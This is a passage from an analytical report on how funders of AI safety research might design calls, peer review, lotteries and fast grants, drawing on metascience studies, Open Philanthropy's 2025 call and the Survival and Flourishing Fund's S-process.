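Seed grants depend on people bringing ideas to the funder, but a funder can also announce what it wants and invite proposals. How well this works depends on whether researchers will change subject for money. Myers (2020) tried to measure this in *The Elasticity of Science*, using several hundred targeted calls that the National Institutes of Health issued between 2006 and 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each. The study relies more on an economic model than a clean natural experiment would, because scientists chose which calls to enter and had to consider who else might apply.

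Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work, and found that similarity affected the chance of applying far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore appeals mainly to people who are already doing almost exactly the work it funds.

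In an earlier draft, Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which he called a small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduced that draft's abstract. The published abstract gives no such figure and says only that the costs of switching are large.

Targeted calls can still be worthwhile despite their extra cost. The draft found that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. The published version is slightly more favourable to targeted calls, suggesting that more productive scientists applied to them and may have more than made up for the extra cost. This fits the survey evidence that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

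### The 2025 call for technical research

Open Philanthropy's call, which closed in April 2025, is the obvious place to apply these findings. Favaloro had earlier set up a new technical grantmaking team and planned an open call. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call listed 21 research areas, with some marked as favourites and others as having to meet a high bar.

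| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and stress-testing AI systems | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Spread evenly, $40 million is about $1.9 million per area. At the price in Myers's draft, the whole sum would pay for 40 researchers to change direction slightly for one year. That price probably doesn't apply to AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new animals and years of training, whereas someone who studies attacks on language models can move to a neighbouring safety topic with the same computers and students. However, machine learning researchers can earn far more in industry than most biologists can, so it may take more money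 to interest them.

The topics Open Philanthropy favoured look sensible given this evidence. Finding inputs that make a model misbehave, for example, is close to what many security and machine learning researchers already do. The short first stage also let outsiders find out with little effort whether they had a chance. If similarity matters as much in AI as it did in biomedicine, wording a call so that more researchers recognise their own work in it may attract more applicants than a larger budget would.

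The call was less inviting to people with unfamiliar ideas. The funder acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Li's study found that evaluators judge familiar work more accurately, which is a reason to accept that bias. But the three high-bar areas included new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI and conceptual work on its risks, where the field may most need ideas that its funders have not had.

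Evidence from the US Air Force suggests that this has a drawback. From 2018 the Air Force ran an open competition, in which small firms could propose anything they thought it needed, alongside competitions on narrow topics such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In NBER's account of the study, by Howell and three colleagues, winning an open award made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology, made the firm more likely to attract venture capital, and increased patenting. Winning a narrow award had no measurable effect on any of these. The open competition attracted more newcomers to defence work, but this only partly explains the difference, because open awards also had larger effects among firms that applied to both kinds of competition.

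The Air Force could eventually see whether it had a use for what a firm had made. An AI safety funder has no comparable test of an unfamiliar idea, and a fully open call would give its few evaluators many more proposals that they are badly placed to judge. The Air Force result therefore supports reserving part of a call for proposals on any topic, while keeping a list of topics for the rest. Open Philanthropy gave priority to work within its 21 areas but expected to fund some work outside them.

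The planned $40 million would be about a quarter of what Coefficient's technical safety team gave in 2025. The team's giving more than tripled that year, but that doesn't establish whether the call moved anyone into the field, because the grants could have gone to people already working on these topics. Coefficient could find out by checking how many winners had published on their topic before applying. If nearly all had, the call may still have funded good research, but a funder that wants new people would probably do better to look for students, who have not yet built a career on another subject.

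## Trials and reanalyses of peer review

Some funders run trials in which they change how they review proposals and measure the effects. AI safety funders can use the results to decide whether they need more formal review.

### Applicants who review one another

In distributed peer review, each applicant reviews some of the other applications. Astronomers developed the system to allocate telescope time. In 2025 the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that experiments on research funding, tried it on fellowships for early-career researchers who study how AI is changing science. The unit chose these fellowships partly because the subject was too new to have many established reviewers, a problem AI safety shares.

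UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, required each applicant in the trial to review about eight applications within four weeks and score them from 1 to 6 (UKRI, 2025). Anyone who missed the deadline lost their own application. UKRI ranked applications by average score and used a lottery only for exact ties.

Applicants might be tempted to give their rivals low scores. UKRI therefore split the applications into two pools, and applicants in each pool reviewed only applications from the other. This protects fully against tactical scoring only if each pool has its own share of the grants, because otherwise the pools still compete. The allocation software also prevented pairs of applicants from reviewing each other, and moderators looked for unjustified low scores.

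The process took about three months less than usual and was 53 to 65 per cent faster than typical UKRI calls, according to the UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)*. These figures imply that a typical call takes around five months and this one took about two. An AI safety funder that already decides within a month has much less time to save.

Most applicants who answered a survey thought the process had taught them something, and 88 per cent said it had improved their grant writing. But Coe reports in *Metascience comes of age* that 66 per cent disagreed that it would find appropriate reviewers for their application. The trial also covered only one call, and faster decisions are not necessarily better.

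The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, ran a more informative test, in which applicants and an ordinary panel judged the same 140 or so proposals. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *Applicants as Reviewers*. Eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage, according to *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, a summary from RoRI, the institute that ran the study. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final decisions differed, although both groups gave similar weight to each criterion and cared most about originality. In an earlier test, 167 applicants for telescope time agreed with one another about as often as members of traditional committees did (*Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots*,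 Physics Today). So applicants seem to be roughly as consistent as panels, but these trials can't show which group chose better research.

Distributed review moves work to applicants and increases the total amount. In the Volkswagen trial, each reviewer spent about 60 per cent less time, but each proposal received at least three times as much attention. If each of grantmaking.ai's 581 applicants had spent 20 minutes on each of eight reviews, together they would have spent 1,549 hours. That is nearly three times as long as three reviewers would have needed to read every application, but it would have freed the field's few grantmakers for other work.

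Having to write eight reviews might also discourage people from submitting careless or machine-written applications, unless they use AI for the reviews too. UKRI banned using AI for reviews in the 2025 trial. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), the rules for a later trial, lets reviewers use AI to polish their wording but not to understand or judge a proposal.

### How many reviewers to use

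Because each proposal in the UK trial had so many reviews, the Metascience Unit could measure how agreement changes with the number of reviewers. Its measure runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate groups reviewing the same proposals. Agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine.

The Spearman–Brown formula connects these figures to the agreement between single reviewers. If r is the agreement for one reviewer and R is the agreement for the average of k reviewers, then

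R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With k = 3 and R = 0.4, r is 0.4 / (3 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.18. The formula then gives 6 × 0.18 / (1 + 5 × 0.18) = 0.57 for six reviewers and 0.67 for nine, which is close to the 0.7 that the unit measured.

To see what these numbers mean for a funder, suppose it picks the top tenth of proposals and a second group of reviewers, of the same size, does the same. If scores follow a bell curve, the two groups would agree on this share of their choices:

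| Reviewers per proposal | Agreement | Choices that both groups would make |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.57 | 37% |
| 9 | 0.67 | 44% |
| 18 | 0.80 | 56% |

A single reviewer does only slightly better than chance, which would produce 10 per cent agreement, at picking the proposals that another reviewer would pick. AI safety grantmakers often decide almost alone, but they can interview applicants, call referees and ask for changes, so they may be more consistent than people who only read a proposal. A funder could test this by having two grantmakers independently investigate the same 30 applications.

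The table also shows diminishing returns, since the first two extra reviewers add more agreement than the next three. Wang cites a study in which the average score predicted a funding board's decisions much better than one reviewer's score did, but using more than four reviewers did not materially improve the prediction.

Stafford, a psychologist who worked on the Volkswagen trial, writes in *Distributed Peer Review* that no number of extra judgements would have produced a stable ranking. Average scores from a large enough pool must settle eventually, so the claim is best read as applying to any number of reviewers a funder could recruit. Stafford suspects that reviewers applied different standards, some caring most about methods and others about impact. If so, clearer instructions might help more than extra reviewers. AI safety funders have even more reason to try clearer instructions, because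 their evaluators may disagree about which problems matter as well as about how good a proposal is.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Measures of agreement can't show whether reviewers have all recognised a good proposal or all made the same mistake. Suppose that half of the 0.18 agreement between single reviewers reflects the quality of the proposals and the other half reflects a shared liking for fashionable topics. Going from three reviewers to nine would raise agreement from 0.40 to 0.67, but the correlation between the average score and true quality would rise only from 0.45 to 0.58. Adding more reviewers could never raise that correlation above 0.71. If all of the agreement reflected quality, the correlation with nine reviewers would be 0.82.

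Shared errors among reviewers are a serious concern in AI safety, where many potential reviewers attended the same training programmes, read the same forums and depend on the same funder. They may make the same mistakes about which research directions are promising. High agreement among them would then make a funder more confident without making its decisions more accurate. Reviewers from other fields would make different errors, which averaging the scores can partly cancel.

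Nobody has a direct measure of peer review's accuracy. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 experiments on it, none of which observed the true quality of the work. Researchers usually use later citations instead. Wang cites a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood research grants in which review scores barely distinguished those that led to a highly cited paper from those that didn't. Given one grant of each kind, choosing by score would have picked the right one 52 per cent of the time. But the study included only funded grants, and reviewers may be much better at telling a good proposal from a bad one than at separating two good ones.

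Boudreau concludes that peer review is more reliable for removing weak work than for ranking strong work. In one experiment, researchers planted errors in a manuscript and sent it to reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers found fewer than half of the errors, yet only 15 of 203 reviews recommended accepting the manuscript.

For an AI safety funder, this suggests using one or two quick reviews to remove weak applications and then investigating the rest in other ways. Boudreau's explanation is that reviewers share basic standards for recognising bad work. AI safety researchers share standards for running an experiment or writing software, but they have fewer shared standards for deciding whether a line of theoretical work is worth pursuing, so a quick filter is riskier for theoretical proposals.

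### Experts and unfamiliar ideas

A funder also has to decide how close its reviewers' expertise should be to a proposal's subject. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this at an American medical school in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease to each of 142 medical researchers. The reviewers worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and scored each one from 1 to 10.

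Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords on each reviewer's papers with those a librarian had assigned to each proposal. Reviewers whose keywords matched a proposal's more closely gave it lower scores, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. Because assignment was random, we can conclude that closeness caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws.

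This seems to contradict Li's finding that having an insider on a committee helps an applicant, but Li's reviewers knew whose proposals they were reading and discussed them together. Insiders may be harder on ideas close to their own work but kinder to people they know, which would explain both results. If so, a funder could hide applicants' names at the first stage to get the experts' criticism with less favouritism, although reviewers in a field this small will guess some of the names.

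Funders also need to be careful when they compare scores from different reviewers. An interpretability proposal sent to two interpretability specialists may score lower than an equally good one sent to two generalists. This effect may not be universal, though, because the Volkswagen trial found no link between reviewers' expertise and their scores. Giving every reviewer a batch of proposals on mixed subjects would let the funder see which reviewers tend to score harshly, and on which subjects.

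Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to very novel proposals, meaning those that combined many keywords no earlier medical paper had combined. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored poorly. This result is less secure than their first because nobody can randomly assign novelty. It rests on 689 of the 2,130 reviews and on adjustments for the proposal's topic, its format and its author's record. With those adjustments, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points below the least novel, but without them the gap is only 0.25 points and could easily be chance. Further adjustments didn't change the result, but Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

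If reviewers undervalue novel work, adding more of them won't help, because they all make the same error. An AI safety funder could ask reviewers to score novelty separately from the chance of success, so it can decide for itself how much risk to take.

### Golden tickets

Another possible remedy is a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Supporters argue that averaging scores leads panels to reject proposals that one reviewer has good reason to strongly favour.

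Wang tested this idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang imagined that the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year, drawn from the rejected ones, and used later citations to compare several ways of choosing them. To imitate golden tickets, Wang looked for papers whose highest score was far above the second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers.

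| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer's unusual support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Papers with the highest average scores ended up 7.75 percentile points above those with one unusually keen reviewer (95 per cent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Papers with a very high single score also did well, but only because they tend to have high averages. Their advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average.

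Many technical AI safety researchers publish at this conference, so the subject matter transfers better than most evidence from biomedicine. The test is less like a real golden ticket, because no reviewer had one to use. A reviewer with a single ticket might save it for a case where they know something that a score can't express. Wang also studied finished papers rather than proposals, and could trace citations for only 70 per cent of them. Most importantly, the result concerns average citations. A golden ticket is meant to find the rare project that succeeds enormously, and it could do that while performing no better than a lottery on average.

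The result is still a reason not to treat one high score as evidence of hidden merit. The same concern applies to evaluators' valuations in the S-process. ARPA-E's directors could at least read an enthusiastic reviewer's reasons. An AI safety funder that wants golden tickets should ask the reviewer to write down what the others missed, and keep the note to check later. A funder that only has some money left over should by default fund the next proposals on its existing ranking rather than use golden tickets.

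### Lotteries among good proposals

When reviewers judge several proposals near the cutoff fundable but can't separate them, a funder can choose among them by lottery. This is called partial randomisation. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using it in 2013. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) lists several funders that have followed, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation.

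Many of these funders set a quality threshold and draw lots among all the proposals above it. Goldberg and colleagues object that such a lottery can fund a proposal whose scores ranged from 3 to 4 and reject a better-rated one whose scores ranged from 5 to 6. The Swiss National Science Foundation avoids the most obvious cases of this. It estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal, funds those whose whole range is above the cutoff, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

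Even then, a funder who can put probabilities on each proposal's quality can expect to do at least as well by picking the best bets as by randomising, as Goldberg and colleagues prove. In their framework, a lottery makes sense when the funder can't estimate those probabilities and wants to limit the damage if its ranking is badly wrong. Much of AI safety funding fits this description reasonably well.

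The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials and judged the evidence insufficient to suggest that partial randomisation is a highly effective tool. One of its arguments, as Coe summarises it, is that even a gap of 0.2 marks between two proposals suggests some difference between them. Another common reason for using lotteries is to reduce bias, and UKRI (2025) sees potential for this after analysing two of its schemes. But *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review* (Hulkes, Brophy and Steyn, 2025) reports from a simulation that lotteries as funders normally use them barely change bias, and that randomising can make decisions less reliable.

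Choosing by lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff probably does little harm. Wang cites a case in which a US economic stimulus law let a health agency fund 165 grants it would normally have rejected. Their citations per dollar were statistically indistinguishable from those of 458 grants above the usual cutoff.

Lotteries also save less work than people might expect, because reviewers still have to decide which proposals enter the draw. *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation* (Davies and Ingram, 2023) describes a small scheme at the University of Leeds with 26 eligible applications. Six entered the lottery and one of them won. Participants reported modest gains in efficiency and fairness.

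A lottery is worth considering for a small AI safety funder that has many more fundable proposals than money, if the grants are of similar size and further investigation would cost more than the information is worth. Grantmaking.ai's round came close to these conditions, with 91 endorsed projects and 33 grants. A large funder that can afford every proposal above its bar doesn't need a lottery. A lottery also makes little sense for a $20 million grant, because another week of investigation would cost little by comparison.

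Lotteries might benefit the field most by letting funders measure the counterfactual effect of grants. If grantmaking.ai had drawn its 33 winners at random from the 91, it could have compared them with the other 58 a year later without wondering whether the winners were better to begin with. The comparison would have been crude. If half of the unfunded group were still working on AI safety, the funded group's share would have to be about 30 percentage points higher for the study to be likely to detect the effect. Several small funders could get a more precise answer by running the same kind of lottery and combining their results. A one-year follow-up would be fast enough to be useful even on fairly short AI timelines.

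### Formal review in AI safety

A few AI safety programmes have used the methods of ordinary science funding. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute ran the first large open competition for AI safety research, mostly with money from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams applied, and after expert review the institute gave about $7 million to 37 of them. The US National Science Foundation used its normal review process for its programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and announced $10.9 million in grants in 2023.

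Schmidt Sciences has run calls for research on the science of AI safety and announced a first group of 27 projects, worth $10 million, in early 2025. Later that year the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with a coalition of public, corporate and philanthropic partners. The project started with £15 million, offers grants of up to £1 million, and has an expert advisory board.

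These programmes show that AI safety funders can organise formal review, at least for research proposals from academics and established teams, but not that formal review selects better projects than a single grantmaker would. Enough time has passed since the 2015 competition to study its results. If the institute still has its reviewers' scores, someone could check whether the highest-scoring teams later did the most useful work, and what the 260 or so rejected teams did instead.

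### Whether there are enough reviewers

A competition with 300 applications and six reviews of each needs 1,800 reviews. If each reviewer takes 15, as in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, the funder needs 120 reviewers. AI safety has perhaps 60 grantmakers, but researchers can review too. Much technical safety work is close enough to machine learning or computer security that people in those fields can judge its methods, so there are probably enough reviewers for those topics.

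Reviewers without conflicts of interest are harder to find for specialised topics. Suppose only 12 people understand a topic well, and each has a close tie to half of the others. When one of them applies, five or six are left without a conflict, which is enough for three reviews but not for nine. Even those five or six may see the applicant as a rival or share the applicant's assumptions. Stafford argues that these problems make some reviewers too expert, and regards how close a reviewer should be to the proposal's topic as an open question.

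Distributed review enlarges the pool of reviewers, but the quality of the reviews depends on who applies. According to the UK rules, reviewers' expertise will reflect that of the applicants. Distributed review could work for a call aimed at researchers who have already published on AI safety. In a round for career changers, applicants would judge each other's plans to enter a field that none of them knows well.

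AI safety funders would also need stricter conflict rules than UKRI, which automatically avoids sending reviewers applications from their own institution and otherwise relies partly on people to declare conflicts. A rule based on institutions would miss many personal ties in AI safety. Dependence on a common funder is harder to deal with, because Coefficient Giving supports so many organisations that excluding all its grantees would remove a large share of the experts. Anonymous reviews would at least make it easier for grantees to criticise a project they think their funder likes.

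When reviewers are scarce, funders should assign them to the largest grants. Nine outside reviewers working ten hours each at $200 an hour cost $18,000. That is more than half of an average grantmaking.ai grant, but less than a thousandth of a $20 million grant to a new organisation.

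## Surveys and records on fast grants

Outside reviews take time and money, and some funders have cut them to a few minutes. The best-known case is Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set up in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19. Scientists could complete the application form in under half an hour. The founders aimed to answer within 48 hours, whereas the National Institutes of Health typically took 200 to 600 days to decide.

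### How Fast Grants chose

The three founders described the programme a year later in an essay for the magazine Future. They raised more than $50 million, received more than 6,000 applications and made more than 260 grants. The first winners heard back within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to look at results from earlier work.

Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That comes to four to eight minutes per application. At least three people reviewed every funded project, but strong support from one or two of them was enough for it to be funded.

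Such short reviews were possible partly because only scientists who ran their own research programmes and already worked on COVID-19 could apply. Universities had already spent years vetting these people, whereas a funder of career changers can't rely on such vetting. A large share of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, even though reviewers did not formally score reputation. The founders had expected to find neglected scientists outside the most prestigious universities.

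Fast funding also helped only where lack of money was the obstacle. Fast Grants funded several drug trials in the US, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them.

Other funders have since copied the format. Impetus Grants did so for research on ageing, and the National Institutes of Health ran a temporary fast programme called RADx, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*.

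### What the winners said

The founders later surveyed their recipients. Of those who answered, 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32 per cent said the grant had sped it up by "a few months".

They also asked what recipients would do if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. In response, 78 per cent said they would change their research "a lot", 81 per cent said it would become more ambitious, and 62 per cent said they would work outside their usual field. Only 44 per cent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely, which is the closest of these answers to exploration in Manso's sense.

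The founders surveyed only grant recipients, not the 5,700 or so applicants they had turned down, so nobody knows how many of the rejected projects went ahead anyway. If half of them found money within a few months, the 64 per cent figure would be much too high. Recipients also have a motive to tell a donor that its money was decisive, and the essay doesn't give the number who replied. The founders concede that most recipients might have raised the money eventually. Their best guess is that some important work happened about six months sooner.

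The crisis also made it easier to choose projects. In 2020 almost everyone wanted cheaper tests and working drugs, and the founders say they picked "the most obvious bets". Reviewers can spot an obvious bet in five minutes, but they can't judge a theory of how to align superintelligent AI that quickly when experts disagree about whether the approach makes sense. For AI safety, Fast Grants is therefore good evidence that a handful of part-time staff can run a large round in days, but weak evidence about how well they would choose projects.

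### What happens when money arrives late

Better evidence on delay comes from renewals of the National Institutes of Health's standard research grant. Sometimes a renewal succeeds but the money comes late, for instance because Congress has not passed a budget. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) compared laboratories whose money came more than 30 days late with laboratories that had no such delay. Both groups had won renewal, so the difference between them reflects the delay, not rejection.

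Laboratories with only one such grant spent 52 per cent less than the others over the 16 months around the gap, and 96 per cent less in the worst month. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending steady. Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether publications fell.

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax records to follow the people who worked in these laboratories. In laboratories with a single grant, a funding gap raised the chance of having no job in the US by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. Roughly half of the additional people without US jobs had left the country, and most published less. The rise was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs, with no effect on faculty employment. People who kept working in the US earned 20 per cent less than peers whose funding was not interrupted.

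The gaps were not random, since the agency may hurry the renewals it likes best. But the results held when Tham and colleagues adjusted for how many times a renewal had to be resubmitted, a rough sign of its perceived quality. They also found no effect on staff in laboratories with several grants, which is hard to explain if interrupted laboratories were simply worse.

Like a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory, an independent AI safety researcher has one source of income and no permanent post, so the damage could be at least as large. The researcher would be more likely to join an AI company than to leave the country, though, and might still work on safety there.

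The harm in these studies came from gaps in funding, not from slow review as such. A funder that takes three months to review a renewal can avoid this harm by starting four months before the old grant ends. Gaps of more than 90 days were no worse for careers than gaps of 30 to 90 days, so shortening a five-month gap to four would probably protect few careers. A small bridging grant that closes the gap entirely would help more.

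### Decision times in AI safety

AI safety funders publish decision times that vary widely, and Manifund has collected most of them. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice to the university's scientists, gives the average size of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building grants.

| Programme | Usual grant | Time to decision | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days | Average |
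| Falcon Fund, on Manifund | $25,000 to $150,000 | 1 week | Target |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days | Average |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | 21 days | Target for a decision or an invitation to a call |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 4 weeks | Estimate |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | 6 to 8 weeks | Estimate, currently longer |
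| Lightcone Commons, first round | Varies | 2 months | Planned, from the deadline |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity building | About $300,000 | Within 3 months | Limit for most applications |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | About $550,000 | 5 months | Actual, from the deadline |

Funders can miss their target dates for decisions. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on two AI safety calls in summer 2026 and had not publicly named any winners by 1 November, though it may have told them privately. Payment can also lag behind a decision. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* says the 2023 programme offered answers within 14 days to applicants who asked for them. One applicant heard within a week but still had not been paid two months later.

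Coefficient Giving says it has sped up by shortening investigations and cutting steps, especially for grants clearly above its bar. It cites its 12-day approval of a grant for Tsimerman's institute. Yet its published time limit for deciding on capacity-building grants has grown. When Rose and Bergal described the programme at Open Philanthropy, they expected to make most decisions within eight weeks. The typical wait may still have fallen, and Coefficient could show whether it has by publishing the median. Coefficient aimed to review career-transition proposals within six weeks. BlueDot, which has taken over that programme, now takes about two.

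The Survival and Flourishing Fund has become slower for people who miss its deadline. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, and the fund has held one main round a year since. Someone who has an idea at a random point in the year waits six months on average for the next deadline and then about five for the result. Speculation grants, which individuals approve from their own budgets, cover part of this wait. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, according to the fund.

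### Fast grants at BlueDot and OpenAI

BlueDot comes closest to Fast Grants in volume. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year, not counting its seed grants. Later in the month, BlueDot's *Grants* page listed 1,359 Rapid Grants worth $4.3 million, nearly 180 more than three weeks earlier. It also listed 84 career transition grants worth $5.3 million, 11 media grants and 19 seed grants. (The career total had been 95 on 1 November. BlueDot may have moved the 11 media grants out of it.)

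BlueDot applies more checks to larger grants. Its *Rapid Grants* requires only a short report at the end. When the maximum Rapid Grant was still $10,000, BlueDot warned in *We’ve given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* that it might call applicants who wanted more than $5,000. For larger sums, its *Career Transition Grants* requires applicants to provide work samples and milestones, and staff may interview them or contact a referee. Recipients then send weekly updates.

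BlueDot is also more likely to give Rapid Grants to people who have taken or taught its courses or are active in the field. This saves time without necessarily making decisions less accurate, because a teacher who has watched someone work for weeks knows things that a grantmaker would not learn from an application form. However, equally good applicants whom BlueDot doesn't know have a worse chance.

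OpenAI had earlier tried fast grants with much larger sums. In December 2023 it announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Awards ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline. That May, within months of choosing the grants, it disbanded its Superalignment team, the group best placed to learn from those choices. Funders that decide quickly depend more than others on checking afterwards which decisions were wrong.

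### How costly a month has to be

Suppose a funder can decide today or spend another month checking. Let q be the share of quick grants that succeed and c the share that succeed after the extra month. Let h be the harm a failed grant does, as a fraction of the good a successful one does. If the funder makes the same number of grants either way, and delay reduces the good but not the harm, the quick decision is better when a month destroys more than

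(1 + h) × (c − q) / c

of a successful project's value. With 60 per cent success for quick grants, 75 per cent for careful ones and harmless failures, the threshold is 0.15 / 0.75, or 20 per cent. It changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Quick success rate (careful: 75%) | Failures harmless | Failures do half as much harm as successes do good | Failures do equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
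| 60% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

For a project that would be useful at a steady rate until AI surpasses top experts, a one-month delay loses 8 per cent of the project's value if that point comes at the start of 2028, about 13 months away, and 3 per cent if it comes in mid-2029. Short timelines alone therefore justify skipping a check only if the check would hardly have improved the choice.

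Competing job offers can matter more. If one in five strong applicants would take another job during the month, the combined loss on the shorter timeline is 1 − 0.92 × 0.80, or 26 per cent. At a 60 per cent success rate, a loss that large favours the quick decision if failures are harmless, but not if they do half as much harm as successes do good. The 26 per cent estimate is somewhat too high, because the funder could give the money to someone else. Brewer's story of two researchers with other offers shows that such losses are possible, but it doesn't show that they are this common.

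These success rates are invented, and a funder most needs to know how much an extra month of review would raise the real one. The Fast Grants founders doubt that more reviewing would have changed many of their decisions, but they didn't test this. An AI safety funder could test it with little extra work by recording a provisional decision after five days, finishing its normal review and counting how often the decision changed.

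Applications probably spend much of a three-month wait in a queue, which does nothing for them. A grantmaker can do ten hours of careful review within a week. Fast refusals also help by freeing applicants to look elsewhere. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for the information that would let him say no soonest.

If a funder is short of staff and a careful decision takes twice as many hours as a quick one, it can make either one careful grant with a 75 per cent chance of success or two quick grants with a 60 per cent chance each. If money is plentiful and failures do no harm, the two quick grants are better, with 1.2 expected successes against 0.75. If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the careful grant is better, with an expected net benefit equal to 0.5 successes against 0.4.

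### Large grants and dangerous work

If a $3,000 grant fails, the funder usually loses only that money and a few weeks of someone's time, and can refuse the next request. A $20 million grant to a new organisation is much harder to reverse, since people will have left other jobs to join. Such a grant lasts for years, so another month of investigation is a short delay by comparison. Meanwhile, the funder can quickly make a small first grant that pays the founders to start planning and recruiting.

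But the size of a grant is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A few thousand dollars could pay for a tool that strips the safeguards from AI models, or for experiments that make dangerous systems easier to build. Nobody can withdraw such work once it is public. BlueDot's fast grants also cover biosecurity, where a careless publication could help someone make a pathogen.

Projects like these need slower review whatever they cost. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's partner organisation formed a panel of nine outside groups to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of benefit and harm was in dispute. A small programme can't consult nine organisations about a $3,000 request, but it could add one question to its form about how the project might do harm if it worked, and hold back the few applications with worrying answers.

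## How the S-process and Lightcone Commons turn evaluators' opinions into grants

The nine outside groups could comment only on grants already proposed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets its proposals from the S-process, in which a computer program calculates grants from evaluators' estimates. The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators and funders can change their estimates during the round and see where the money would go.

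### From estimates to grant amounts

An evaluator gives each project a marginal value function, a curve that states how much good each further dollar would do. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the amount beyond which more money would be useless. If it is a straight line, then

value of the next dollar = v × (1 − x / m),

where v is the value of the first dollar, x is what the project has already received in the round, and m is the amount at which the value reaches zero.

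Suppose an evaluator has $150,000 to give to two projects, Alpha and Beta. Alpha's first dollar is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $200,000. Beta's first dollar is worth 6, and the value falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The program hands out the money in small steps, each time to the project where the next dollar is worth more. Alpha gets the first $80,000, by which point its next dollar is worth 6, the same as Beta's. The program then divides the remaining $70,000 so that the next dollar stays equally valuable at both projects. Alpha ends up with $100,000 and Beta with $50,000, and another dollar would be worth 5 at either.

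Funders draw the same kind of curve for evaluators. A funder might think Alice has the best judgement but expect her to run out of excellent projects after $2 million, and so prefer Bob's choices after that. The program divides the funder's money between Alice and Bob accordingly, and they take turns spending their shares. Each turn depends on what projects have already received, so if Alice has given Alpha all it can use, Bob's money goes to his next choice.

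Multiplying all of Alice's values by ten wouldn't change the result, because the program compares them only with one another. A generous evaluator therefore has no more influence than a strict one, which is an advantage over averaging raw scores.

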